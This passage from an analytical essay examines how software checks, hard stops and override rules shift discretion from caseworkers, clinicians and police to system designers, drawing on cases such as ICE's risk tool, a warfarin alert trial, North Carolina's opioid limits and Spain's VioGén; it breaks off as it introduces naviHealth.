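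He agreed that explicit structure suits some settings better than others. The technology had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for organising contact between researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. As a rule of thumb, he expected people to resent structure where they had worked loosely, as people do over email, and to welcome it where they had been struggling with paper forms and inflexible data systems. By this rule, a check on the arithmetic in a housing application should meet little resistance because the work is mostly forms, but a check on a home visit should meet more because the work is looser, like the researchers'.

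Winograd also agreed that a representation of work succeeds only if the people who do that work help make it. The firm that sold The Coordinator's successors had built a graphical tool so that staff could describe their own workflows without specialist knowledge. He conceded that this might not be participatory design in every sense. Management may still make the final choice of categories after consulting staff in this way.

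He called it a dangerous form of blindness to believe that any representation captures everything meaningful in a situation. His example was a bookkeeper who thinks the accounts must be in order because spreadsheets make no arithmetic errors. An official who takes VALID to mean "correct" makes the same mistake.

### What her critics said

The journal Computer Supported Cooperative Work (1994) published twelve commentaries on the exchange, and Suchman answered them in the same issue. One commentator, Richard Harper, called it a missed opportunity that she had not studied The Coordinator in use. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, conceded this and said she had relied on the designers' writings, but argued that what designers say about their products is open to criticism in its own right. She said a full analysis would also look at how far those claims end up in the product, how the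 design work proceeds, and what users do with the result.

That defends her reading of the texts but leaves the effect on office workers unknown. The few field reports she had cited in 1993 complicate the charge of discipline, since users took up some features of The Coordinator and ignored others. She suggested that its success might have come more from this adaptability than from the theory behind it. But the reports give little reason to expect the same freedom with gates, because the caseworker can't ignore a locked payment form and still pay the family.

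Dave Randall doubted that categories have political force of their own. When missionaries banned native names, he asked, did the new names cut later generations off from their past, or did the ban? Suchman answered that both did. The same is true of the payment form. The categories limit what the caseworker can record about the brother, and the lock stops her from proceeding without choosing one. Unlocking the form would let her pay the family, but the agency's statistics would still show no temporary carers.

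Michael Lynch separated two claims that The Coordinator's designers had treated as one. They claimed that it made visible a structure already present in office life, and that it supplied a standard to which people could be held. A vendor who says that a check only writes down the agency's existing policy is making the first kind of claim, which the agency can test against the manual. If the agency uses the check to decide which payments go out, the check also becomes a standard, even where it describes the policy incorrectly.

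Another commentator, Bill Curtis, expected people to judge coordination software on performance, not politics. Suchman replied that measuring performance requires an objective, and that choosing one is political because groups within an organisation want different things. For example, a benefits office could count wrong payments or the days that families wait for a correct one, and the same check might do well on one measure and badly on the other. Wanda Orlikowski held, and Suchman agreed, that a category system can enable people or constrain them, and that only a study of its content, its setting and the people involved can show which.

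Suchman objected that The Coordinator's designers had presented a managerial view of office problems as universal, which obscured other people's concerns. She did not oppose categories or consider a manager's point of view oppressive in itself. For her, the central question was who gets to define the categories, and who or what they are applied to. Agre's commentary, *Accountability and discipline* (1994), made a related argument, and Suchman credits him with calling for analysis of the institutions and social orders around technical systems.

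### From officials to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch government agencies that process many individual cases changed as computers took over more of the work. In a street-level bureaucracy, the kind Lipsky studied, officials deal with citizens and decide their cases. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through electronic forms with fixed fields and programmed decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides most cases, and the people who design it have the most discretion.

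Student grants are one of their two main examples. Officials originally had to decide whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and the ministry regarded a grant more as a favour than a right. Many officials knew their students, and they telephoned to ask how someone was getting on or rang the dean to check on academic progress. If the parents were small shopkeepers without proper accounts, the official estimated their income.

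In the mid-1960s the department began to use computers, at first to store information and print decisions. Each step the computer took over had to follow a standard procedure, so the department had to spell out how it assessed people. The growing number of applicants also pushed the department to standardise. Officials' scope for judgement shrank gradually as more of the procedure became fixed in advance.

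Checks on officials predate the computers. Bovens and Zouridis mention that Dutch municipal social services used to send welfare workers' decisions to a member of the legal staff, who reviewed their lawfulness before they took effect. A semantic check applied to the caseworker's own reasoning would have much the same purpose. But a legal colleague can hear about the chemotherapy and change his mind, while a program can take it into account only if its designer has provided for it.

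### Testing the account

In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the thesis eighteen years later and limited it to large agencies that make decisions in bulk, such as tax and social security offices. They made no claim about the police, social work, schools or courts, though they saw some of the same trends there. The study also doesn't cover hospitals or electricity control rooms, so the thesis is a hypothesis when applied to clinicians and grid controllers.

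Within those limits, software has clearly taken over decisions from officials. In 2014, software decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications, and officials handled the rest because of a possible fraud risk, an international element or missing data. Software also decided about 90% of some 11 million annual tax returns. Predefined rules selected the returns that tax officials would see, so the designers influenced even the cases they left to people.

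Agencies also reuse each other's decisions. Once the tax authority has established a person's income, the figure enters a national database, and other agencies use it for means-tested payments. A definition written for one agency's software can therefore settle a case at another, where the official handling the case had no part in writing the definition and can't change it.

Research on front-line staff gives more mixed results. One Dutch study that Zouridis and colleagues review found that information technology reduced inspectors' leeway, but that inspectors acted strategically to protect what remained. Another, by Jorna and Wagenaar, concluded that operational staff kept room for interpretation and that the technology hid their discretion instead of moving it. In complicated areas of law, officials could still influence the outcome through the information they entered. The caseworker might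 record the brother as arriving on the date he last returned from his own flat, which would put him under ninety days. The family would then get paid, but the record would be false or doubtful, and the designer would never learn that the rule had failed.

Jorna and Wagenaar also noticed that work instructions, reports and management information systems replaced conversations between front-line staff and the people who wrote the rules. If they are right, the people who gain the power to define categories also lose one of their main ways of finding out where the categories don't fit.

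Work on language models in public services supports the same conclusion, although none of it tests semantic checks. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned that some families stayed involved with it for longer than necessary. Caseworkers there draw up a service plan with each family. One objective in a plan might be that a child grows up with parents who handle conflict well, and the matching activity might be for a named parent to learn to control his anger. The researchers used language models to find the case notes relevant to these goals, so that the agency could follow a family's progress.

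The models could help to signal progress or deviation from the plan. They failed to detect the courses of events that take social work training to interpret, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with. Families and caseworkers had helped write the goals, as Winograd recommended, and the agency's practitioners had joined in the research, but their participation did not overcome the limits of the representation. The agency's initial concern was also length of involvement, which differs somewhat from the concern of a caseworker who suspects that a child is in danger. Stronger models might miss less, but the researchers used models that could run locally because the notes were so sensitive.

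*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studies the Canadian government's first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Departments use 86% of these systems internally, for efficiency. Das and colleagues argue that the register leaves out most of the information needed to tell whether discretion has moved, including the judgement and training that staff need to run the systems. The fields they describe cover the developer, the vendor, the data sources and the intended results, but not who may change a rule or a threshold. Because they examined the register and not the systems, they can show that this information is missing from public view, but not who holds the power in any particular department.

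### Changes after launch

An agency usually approves a system once, but the system keeps changing. Zouridis and colleagues report that agencies now rely less on large new systems than on self-organising teams of engineers, who continually propose small applications and links for management to accept or refuse. They think these engineers' discretion has grown since 2000. Any one proposal may look too minor to count as policy, and no one has to present the combined result to a minister or to the staff who work with it.

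The vendor can change how a check interprets text without changing the written rules. If it replaces the language model that does the translation, the ninety-day rule stays the same, but the new model may count "staying with the family" as residence where the old one did not. Pokharel and colleagues found that different models ranked the same homeless households differently. That is a reason to expect such shifts, but it doesn't show how often they would alter a verdict. Staff used to the old system would find that similar files now got different verdicts, with no amended rule to explain why.

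Centrally set thresholds have similar effects. When An and colleagues required three matching translations instead of one, their check confirmed fewer wrong answers but also far fewer valid ones, even though the policy stayed the same. If an office's payment form unlocks only when the check returns VALID, an administrator who sets this threshold is deciding how much to delay claimants in order to prevent errors. The administrator may not realise this if the setting is labelled only "confidence".

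The designer can also remove an option. If an update removes "temporary carer" from the menu because few people chose it, the caseworker keeps her legal power to make an exception but can no longer record one. Low use is weak evidence that a category is unnecessary, because exceptions are rare by definition.

van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018) argue that the hierarchical, judicial and political controls of the street-level era are no longer sufficient for system-level bureaucracies. Small technical changes illustrate the difficulty. A supervisor who signs off individual cases won't see that a threshold has moved, and a court that hears one family's appeal decides on that family's payment. The setting may meanwhile affect thousands of people who don't appeal.

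### The detention risk tool

In US immigration enforcement, a central office once removed an option but left officers' formal authority in place. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the Risk Classification Assessment in the early 2010s. The program scored arrested immigrants on their risk of absconding and their danger to the public, then recommended whether to detain or release them. Because the program scored risk, it is relevant to semantic checks only as an analogy.

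Reuters reported in June 2018 that ICE had changed the tool the previous year so that it no longer recommended release, to bring it into line with the Trump administration's policy. The agency confirmed the change and pointed out that its staff could still override the tool. Officers therefore kept the right to release a low-risk person, but they had to justify the decision without a recommendation to support it.

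Later work suggests that the episode was not isolated. In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Robert Koulish and Kate Evans found that ICE had adjusted the tool repeatedly since its introduction, and that recommendations to release had become rarer. In a lawsuit over ICE's New York office, the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders used government data to show that the office released about 47% of the people it rated as low risk between 2013 and June 2017, but only about 3% from then until September 2019.

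The drop is very large, but it can't measure the software's effect. The administration had told the agency to detain more people, and the plaintiffs alleged that the New York office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. In 2020, a federal judge provisionally ordered the office to stop applying that policy. Officers following such a policy might have detained the same people without the software. The case does establish that a central office can change what a tool can recommend while truthfully telling the public that its officers still decide.

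ICE made the change deliberately to carry out a policy, so this is not an example of drift either. One can defend a new administration's right to direct its officers, and elections would mean little if agencies ignored them. The method is harder to defend, because altering a risk tool's recommendations makes a policy look like a finding about the person under arrest. If ICE had published an instruction to detain low-risk people, officers, immigrants and courts would have known what the policy was.

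### Equal treatment and local knowledge

The old Dutch grants office shows why people want central rules. Officials gave some young women less than young men, reasoning that they could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Students in the same position could receive different amounts depending on which official they met, and they could not have known the standard in advance.

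Bovens and Zouridis connect central rules with legality, the principle that the state may act only on the basis of law. In Continental legal systems, this means that an administrative act must rest on a law, the law must set a standard for the act's content, and the administration must apply it. General rules let citizens know their legal position, and elected representatives take part in making them. Voters who think the housing rules are too harsh can vote out the representatives who passed them, but they can't vote out a caseworker who is generous to one family and strict with the next.

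But this argument supports only rules that lawmakers made. If the statute refers only to a "member of the household" and an analyst at the software vendor chose ninety days as the cutoff because the program needed a number, no elected body has decided that a brother who stays for four months belongs to the household. The program would treat every family alike, but its rule would lack the democratic backing that is supposed to justify overruling the caseworker. Zouridis and colleagues add that agencies sometimes have the law changed to fit their systems. This restores formal legality, but it also means the program's requirements have helped shape the law.

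Central rules are easier to correct than an official's private prejudice, which has to be discovered case by case. Anyone who can read the ninety-day rule can find the fault in it, and one amendment fixes it for every future applicant. Until the rule is amended, however, the error affects every applicant in the same situation. Suppose an agency handles 50,000 applications a year, and one in a hundred involves a relative who has come to help for more than ninety days. The rule would misclassify 500 households a year, far more than one biased caseworker could.

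Local knowledge can make decisions fairer, because treating like cases alike requires knowing which cases are alike. On file, the brother resembles a lodger who has moved in permanently, but the caseworker knows about the rented flat and the treatment. The grants official who rang the dean also knew something that no form contained. However, the same official might also have been the one who cut a woman's grant because she could sew. Discretion lets officials use both relevant and irrelevant facts that are missing from the file, and removing it entirely excludes both kinds.

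The case for central control is strongest where an accountable body has chosen the rule and the relevant facts look much the same in every file, as with an age limit or a benefit rate. It is weaker where the law left a term undefined and a designer had to define it, because the caseworker is interpreting the same term and, unlike the designer, has met the family.

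## Warnings, blocks and limited overrides

How much trouble a badly defined category causes the caseworker depends on what the software does with the verdict. It can show a note she can ignore, lock the payment form, or do one of several things in between. Most of the research on these options comes from hospitals, where software has long checked doctors' orders for dangerous doses and drug combinations, so it applies to semantic checks only by analogy.

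### From a passive notice to a missing option

The table orders the arrangements by how much choice they leave the operator.

| Form | What the operator must do to go ahead | In the brother's case |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing | A note appears beside the summary |
| Soft stop | Close the warning | The caseworker closes a pop-up and pays the family |
| Required reason | Enter a justification | She types "temporary care during chemotherapy" and pays |
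| Third-party consent | Get someone else to release the case | A supervisor has to approve the payment |
| Hard stop | She can't go ahead | The form stays locked while the summary calls him a visitor |
| Option removed | She can't select the action | The form has no entry for temporary carers |

A caseworker who meets a hard stop at least knows that the software has blocked her entry, and she can object. If the software has no option for recording a temporary carer, there is no entry to block, so the agency's data won't even show failed attempts to record one.

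Removing options changes behaviour. Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger (2020), in *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, reviewed 27 studies and had to add a category, "restriction of choice", to an existing classification of decision-support tools. The category covers hospitals that deleted a laboratory test from the ordering system or from doctors' lists of preferred tests. Doctors then ordered fewer tests and the hospitals spent less. But the review measured spending, which also falls when doctors can't order tests that patients need.

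Researchers don't name these forms consistently. In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) use "hard stop" for both absolute blocks and blocks that a third party can lift. Lewkowicz and colleagues found the term also used for alerts that a doctor can get past with a click. They distinguish these from restrictive hard stops, which might direct the doctor to telephone the head of the laboratory. Results for "hard stops" are therefore difficult to interpret without knowing what the doctor had to do to get past them.

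### The warfarin trial

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested a near-block on prescribing two drugs together in a randomised trial published in 2010. The drugs were warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The rule behind the alert was unusually well founded. In an account by Penn Medicine, the university's medical organisation, Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

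The researchers randomised 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. In one group, the software blocked any attempt to prescribe both drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. The researchers called this a nearly hard stop. It is stricter than the ordinary requirement to give a reason, but the clinician could still place the order without anyone's consent. The control group kept the existing practice. Penn Medicine describes this practice as an intervention by a pharmacist, but *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes it as a less stringent warning.

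The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and these set off 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the triggering drug within ten minutes of the alert. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-block group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

The trial ran from August 2006 to February 2007, when the university's ethics board stopped it early. Four patients in the near-block group had waited for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None of them came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block so obviously effective that giving the control group anything less would be unethical.

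People who favour blocks can point to the size of the effect. If the near-block group had responded at the control group's rate, about 26 of its alerts would have produced the desired response. Instead, 111 did, roughly 85 more. The near-block also caused four delays, but no injuries. A doctor who finds warnings tiresome might reasonably accept that trade-off on a patient's behalf.

However, not reordering a drug is only a rough measure of good care. A clinician who didn't reorder an antibiotic within ten minutes would have counted as a success even if the patient needed it. The comparison also covers prescriptions rather than bleeds, so it doesn't show how many patients the 85 extra responses protected.

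People who distrust blocks can point to exceptions even to this rule. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, and the combination was justified for some of them, such as certain patients with HIV. If one of the best-supported rules in prescribing can keep patients from drugs they need, a rule such as the ninety-day cutoff, which a designer may have picked for convenience, deserves less trust. The ethics board's change of mind also suggests that experts can't reliably predict a block's side effects, even when they are sure it will work.

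After the trial, the hospitals used a system that prompted a pharmacist to call any doctor who ordered both drugs. The pharmacist could listen to the doctor's reason and accept it, which the software could not do. The call interrupted the doctor, but the hospitals didn't need to write a rule that covered every exception in advance.

### When a block is worth its delays

The wider evidence on hard stops resembles Strom's result. Powers and colleagues found benefits in most of the studies they reviewed, and hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. Eleven studies reported unintended consequences, and the true number is probably higher, since researchers who don't look for side effects rarely report them. In one study that Lewkowicz and colleagues reviewed, hard stops against duplicate laboratory tests saved about $16 per alert, while a gentler "smart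 alert" saved about $3.50.

In its coverage of the review by Powers and colleagues, the trade publisher TechTarget quotes them as urging hospitals to assess possible harms carefully and to involve users throughout design. They also noted that staff in one study probably accepted the hard stops because they rarely encountered them. A block that works well for one dangerous pair of drugs may therefore work less well if an organisation applies it to every sentence in every case summary.

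A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let q be the share of warnings that are false, meaning that the action was acceptable. Suppose operators pass every false warning when the software lets them, and also wrongly pass a share r of the correct ones. If H is the harm that stopping a bad action avoids and D is the cost of blocking an acceptable one, a hard stop does better than a soft stop when

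(1 − q)·r·H > q·D

The left side is the extra harm that a hard stop prevents, and the right side is the harm it does by blocking acceptable actions. In the earlier illustration of a check on 1,000 outputs, 68% of rejections were false. If operators would wrongly override half of the correct warnings, a hard stop is worthwhile only if letting a bad action through does more than about four times as much harm as blocking an acceptable one. If only 10% of warnings are false, a hard stop is worthwhile even when letting a bad action through does a quarter as much harm as blocking an acceptable one.

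The formula leaves out some effects, including the supervisor's time and the temptation to enter false data to get round a block, but it makes one common mistake easy to see. An agency that counts wrong payments but not the weeks families wait has in effect set D to zero, so every hard stop that prevents any error looks worthwhile.

### What override rates do and don't show

Estimating r is difficult because organisations usually know how often staff override warnings but not how often they were right to do so. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug alerts. The upper figure could reflect either careless doctors or worthless alerts.

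Under the assumptions above, the share of warnings that operators override is

q + (1 − q)·r

A manager can't tell from the override rate alone whether replacing a soft stop with a hard one would help or do harm. Suppose a hospital's doctors override 90 of every 100 alerts. If those 90 are all false and the doctors heed the 10 correct ones, a hard stop would prevent no errors and block 90 acceptable orders. If only 50 are false and the doctors also wrongly dismiss 40 of the 50 correct ones, a hard stop would prevent 40 errors and block 50 acceptable orders.

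The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to the important ones. Bell and colleagues note that drug alerts often have low predictive value, meaning that a large share don't correspond to a real danger. This is consistent with alert fatigue, but it also means that many overrides are correct.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that researchers have done little to separate the two explanations. They examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at clinicians. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how often overrides were inappropriate, the figure a hospital most needs when choosing between a soft stop and a hard stop.

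The distinction affects which remedy makes sense. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors' overrides of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate more often than their overrides of other alerts, although interaction alerts weren't the type they overrode most. If general fatigue were the cause, override rates should be similar for every type. The doctors may instead have underestimated how serious drug interactions were, or the alerts may have described them badly. In that case, making the severity clearer would do more good than cutting the number of alerts, which could also remove warnings that patients need.

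Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A benefits agency could use the same measure, but it would need to start measuring before the check had been running for long, and have someone judge a sample of overrides against the full files rather than only count clicks.

High override rates also don't mean that alerts are useless. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 (84%) found that alerts improved prescribing. Benefits appeared in 8 of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs. Only 2 of the 13 trials concealed from recruiters which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the 56 other studies allowed for seasonal changes. The review is probably right that alerts improve prescribing, but it may overstate how reliably they do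 so.

There is less evidence on patients' health. Eleven of the 69 studies reported on it, and seven of those found an improvement, such as fewer falls or shorter stays in intensive care. One found more surgical infections after the alert began, though its researchers considered the rate acceptable.

The review offers limited evidence on whether a warning should interrupt the doctor's work. All four studies of purely passive alerts found better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial. Eight of the twelve randomised trials of interruptive alerts found a benefit. The studies dealt with different drugs and problems, so these results don't establish that passive alerts work better. Nobody has shown, however, that a warning must interrupt to have an effect.

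The purpose of an alert probably matters too. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a scoping review from December 2025, found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts meant to discourage unnecessary tests and treatments. Bell and colleagues found a much higher share for prescribing. The two reviews judged success differently, so the gap is hard to interpret, but it may be easier to persuade a doctor to correct a dose than to give up a routine. A check on a caseworker's established way of handling family carers would be more like trying to change a doctor's routine.

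### From a statute to a software limit

North Carolina's opioid law shows how a legal limit can become stricter on screen. For patients not already taking opioids, the Strengthen Opioid Misuse Prevention Act of 2017 (the STOP Act) limited the first opioid prescription to five days' supply for acute pain and seven days' after surgery. A doctor couldn't attach a refill to that prescription but could write a second one of any length. The law didn't specify how to monitor or enforce the limits.

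Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers for *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (2021). Hospitals had built the limits into their electronic record systems in several ways. Some prescribers saw a link to the law, while others had to click yes or no to say whether they were complying before they could prescribe. A prescriber in a family practice described an outright block, in which "you can't order anything that is outside of the law limits".

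Even a block set at exactly five days prevents a doctor who thinks a particular patient needs six from writing the prescription and defending the decision afterwards. A block would be stricter than the statute if it failed to distinguish a first prescription from a second, or a new patient from one already taking opioids. It is unclear from the interviews how often that happened.

At least one hospital's software suggested a stricter limit than the law. Its prescribing screen opened with three days already filled in for acute pain. A prescriber there had believed for some time that three days was the legal maximum, and learned only during the interview that it was five. Nothing in that account suggests that the software prevented the prescriber from changing the number, but the prescriber had taken the default as a statement of the rule.

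The three-day figure also appears in 2016 guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which advised that three days or less would often be enough for acute pain. Blackburn and colleagues don't trace the hospital's default to this advice, but the coincidence shows how easily guidance, a statute and an employer's preference can become hard to distinguish when each appears only as a number in a box. Blackburn and colleagues observe that prescribers already had trouble telling these sources apart.

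Defaults can also change by accident. In one study that Lewkowicz and colleagues reviewed, an unplanned change to a preselected blood test led doctors to order a more expensive version, which added about $293 a day to costs. An agency that prefilled "household member" for every adult at an address would probably influence decisions similarly, even if caseworkers could change the entry with one click.

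Administrators usually called the North Carolina software changes alerts or reminders and said they supported doctors' own decisions, although many appeared to work as hard stops. Prescribers were more likely to read them as hospital policy. The legislature openly chose a five-day limit, but it isn't clear that anyone in authority decided that doctors should treat three days as the maximum, so this is close to drift.

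Many prescribers welcomed the software anyway, because they had trouble remembering the limits and it protected them from breaking the law by mistake. The family-practice prescriber who described the block said it made the job easier. Losing discretion doesn't always harm the person who had it, particularly when they could lose their licence over a wrong decision. The disadvantage, according to Blackburn and colleagues, is that a prescriber at the screen couldn't adapt the limit to a patient or ask for clarification.

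### Overrides in one direction

Some systems let operators override a result only to make it more cautious. Spanish police have used one such system, VioGén, since 2007 to assess the risk that women will suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. It is a risk score rather than a semantic check, but its rules on overrides are unusually explicit.

A police officer gathers information from the victim, witnesses and other sources, then completes a form. The software assigns a risk level, which determines the protection measures police must provide. According to a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, the version in use until 2024 used classical statistics and a closed list of risk factors, not AI. Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

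The rule still applies in VioGén-2, the recently overhauled system. Spain's Interior Ministry set out the current procedure in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect in mid-2025. The software assigns one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or extreme. Officers may raise the level ("al alza"), both initially and when they reassess a case, if they think the victim needs better protection because of signs that the form doesn't capture. The procedure gives them no equivalent power to lower it.

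The mandatory measures are also a minimum, and officers can add others that they think will help. Officers therefore have a good deal of discretion if they think a woman is in more danger than her score indicates, but almost none if they think she is in less.

Police can still complete the initial form again as new information arrives, within a 72-hour limit, and only the last version becomes the official assessment. They must also reassess active cases regularly. After the first follow-up, the deadline is 72 hours for extreme risk, seven days for high risk and 30 days for medium risk. An overestimate can therefore be corrected when the answers change, but even an experienced officer can't lower the rating by judging that the same answers indicate less risk.

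Officers seldom used the discretion they had in the earlier version. Officials told The New York Times that police accepted the scores about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). An audit by the research group Eticas found the same rate from limited data, according to The Markup (*Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence*, 2022). Neither figure covers VioGén-2.

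If officers could only raise the level, the remaining 5% or so must have been increases. The 95% therefore includes officers who agreed with the score, officers who didn't think about it and officers who thought it was too high but couldn't lower it. A one-way override hides this last group's disagreement, so the acceptance rate will overstate how much the police trust the tool.

Accepting a low score can have severe consequences. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, and found that 55 of the victims had scores of negligible or low risk. That count doesn't measure the tool's accuracy, because the review included only women who were killed, and most women with low scores were not. But it shows that permission to raise a score gives little protection if officers rarely use it. VioGén's four current levels no longer include "negligible".

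The argument for the one-way rule is that wrongly lowering a score can lead to a woman's death, while leaving it too high mainly wastes police time. Overworked officers would also have a reason to lower scores, because each reduction means fewer compulsory visits and calls. The rule prevents this but still lets officers act on a danger that the form misses.

Police time is limited, however, and an officer with many files can't move protection from a woman whose risk she thinks the software has overstated to one whose risk she thinks it has understated. She can raise the second woman's risk level, but she must still give the first all the protection her level requires. The procedure partly addresses this problem: when officers can't provide all the required measures, they must record the shortfall in the system and notify someone who can assign more staff.

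A benefits agency could adopt a similar rule, letting the caseworker override the program to pay a family but not to refuse one. She could then make the exception for the brother, and an official with a grudge couldn't use an override to deny someone help. The agency would have to accept some payments that the rules weren't meant to allow. An agency more worried about fraud than hardship might allow overrides only to refuse payment, in which case the caseworker still couldn't make the exception.

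## What it costs a person to disagree

Suppose the benefits agency adds an override button to the payment form, so the caseworker can pay the family whatever the program's verdict. To use it, she has to fill in a second form explaining why the brother isn't a member of the household, attach proof of his flat in the other town, and wait for a supervisor who approves overrides twice a week. She also has forty other families to help. If the brother turns out to have moved in for good, her name will be on the payment, whereas if she accepts a wrong verdict, the file will show only that she followed procedure.

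US Senator Ed Markey described similar obstacles in hospitals when he introduced a bill on overriding AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he told a Senate committee that some nurses couldn't override a program's recommendation without permission from a supervisor three floors away, and that some health workers faced sanctions for disagreeing with an algorithm. He was repeating what workers had told him, so his account doesn't establish how common these practices are.

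### How sure an operator has to be

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how such costs affect the decision. Let p be the probability, in the operator's own estimation, that the verdict is wrong. A correct override averts harm L, and a mistaken one does harm h. The operator also suffers extra blame b if the override proves mistaken, and every override takes effort c. The expected gain from overriding is

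pL − (1 − p)(h + b) − c

and she overrides when this is above zero, which means when

p > (h + b + c) / (L + h + b)

Suppose withholding a payment from a family entitled to it does 10 units of harm, and paying a family that isn't entitled does 5.

| What the operator faces | b | c | How sure she must be that the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal cost | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Effort only | 0 | 5 | 67% |
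| Blame only | 10 | 0 | 60% |
| Effort and blame | 10 | 5 | 80% |

If disagreeing had no personal cost, the caseworker would pay the family even if she thought the program was probably right, because refusing a deserving family does twice as much harm as paying an undeserving one. With both costs, she lets the verdict stand even when she is 75% sure that the program is wrong, although the button is the same in all four rows.

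In this model, a caseworker is blamed only for mistaken overrides, so the blame b won't deter her if she is certain the verdict is wrong, however large b is. Effort applies to every override. Once the effort c is greater than the amount at stake L, she won't override even if she knows the verdict is wrong, so a laborious procedure does the most damage where L is small. A performance target can work like effort, because it may count an override against her even when the override was right.

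The caseworker's time should count because it has other uses, and an afternoon of paperwork may be too much to spend on correcting a trivial underpayment. Blame can make people careful, but h already includes the harm of a mistake, so adding b = 10 makes the caseworker treat a wrong payment as three times as harmful as it is.

Friction can also prevent bad overrides. A caseworker who believes she is 60% likely to be right, when the true figure is 30%, will do more harm than good by overriding. Raising the threshold from 33% to 67% would stop her, and having to write down a reason might make her realize she doesn't have one. But the same friction would stop a colleague whose 60% estimate was accurate.

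An agency could instead blame the caseworker for accepting a wrong verdict. If that blame is s, the threshold becomes (h + b + c) / (L + s + h + b). With b and s both at 10 and no effort, it falls from 60% to 43%. Equal blame doesn't bring it back to 33%, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. The caseworker could also be blamed whichever way she decided, which she might reasonably resent if she has only a few minutes for each file.

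### Recommendations as reference points

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) study the blame part of this problem in more detail in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action after seeing a program's recommendation, as when a judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant. The judge and the program's designer want the same outcome, except that the judge suffers an extra loss for a mistake made against the recommendation. The threshold above is the same as theirs if the effort term is removed.

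They give two reasons for the additional loss. One is institutional, since departing from the recommendation may trigger an audit or public criticism. The other comes from prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation becomes the reference point, a bad result feels worse after departing from it than after following it. Staff could therefore be reluctant to override a recommendation even if their agency promised never to punish them for it.

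In their simplest example, the judge and the program each see a different number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The defendant will offend or fail to appear if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. Suppose the program recommends jail whenever its number is above 0.5, and jailing a harmless person is as bad as releasing a dangerous one. A judge who follows the evidence should release a quarter of the defendants whom the program recommends for jail. If the judge also faces a personal penalty, twice the size of the harm itself, for releasing someone against the recommendation who then offends, the judge releases only an eighth. For every 1,000 such recommendations, another 125 people stay in jail, about 78 of whom are harmless.

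The judge in this example is still as able to assess defendants as before, but the penalty stops the judge from acting on information the program lacks. Using that information was the reason for having a judge as well as a program. In the housing case, the information would be what the caseworker learned on her two visits.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if people face a penalty for overriding one recommendation, the program should give it less often. They also suggest a "don't know" answer when the program is least certain. The judge then learns that the case is close and faces no penalty for departing from a recommendation. AWS's SATISFIABLE verdict could serve a similar purpose, provided that the payment form doesn't lock when that verdict appears.

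These results come from a theoretical model, so they don't show how large the penalty is in any real court or office. McLaughlin and Spiess cite an empirical study, Albright (2023), which isolated the causal effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weigh risks. That fits the idea that a recommendation can shield a judge from blame. If a person offends after release, a judge who followed a program's advice to release them can point to that advice, but a judge who released them against advice has to defend the decision alone. ICE's officers lost this protection when the agency stopped its risk tool from recommending release.

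### naviHealth and the 1% target

People can also suffer for disagreeing when they have performance targets to meet. The best-documented dispute about this concerns naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation care for US health insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in 2020 through its Optum division. naviHealth mainly served Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers cover older and disabled people at public expense. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* explains that the government pays these insurers a monthly sum for each member, however much care the member needs. An insurer therefore keeps more money when patients leave nursing homes sooner.

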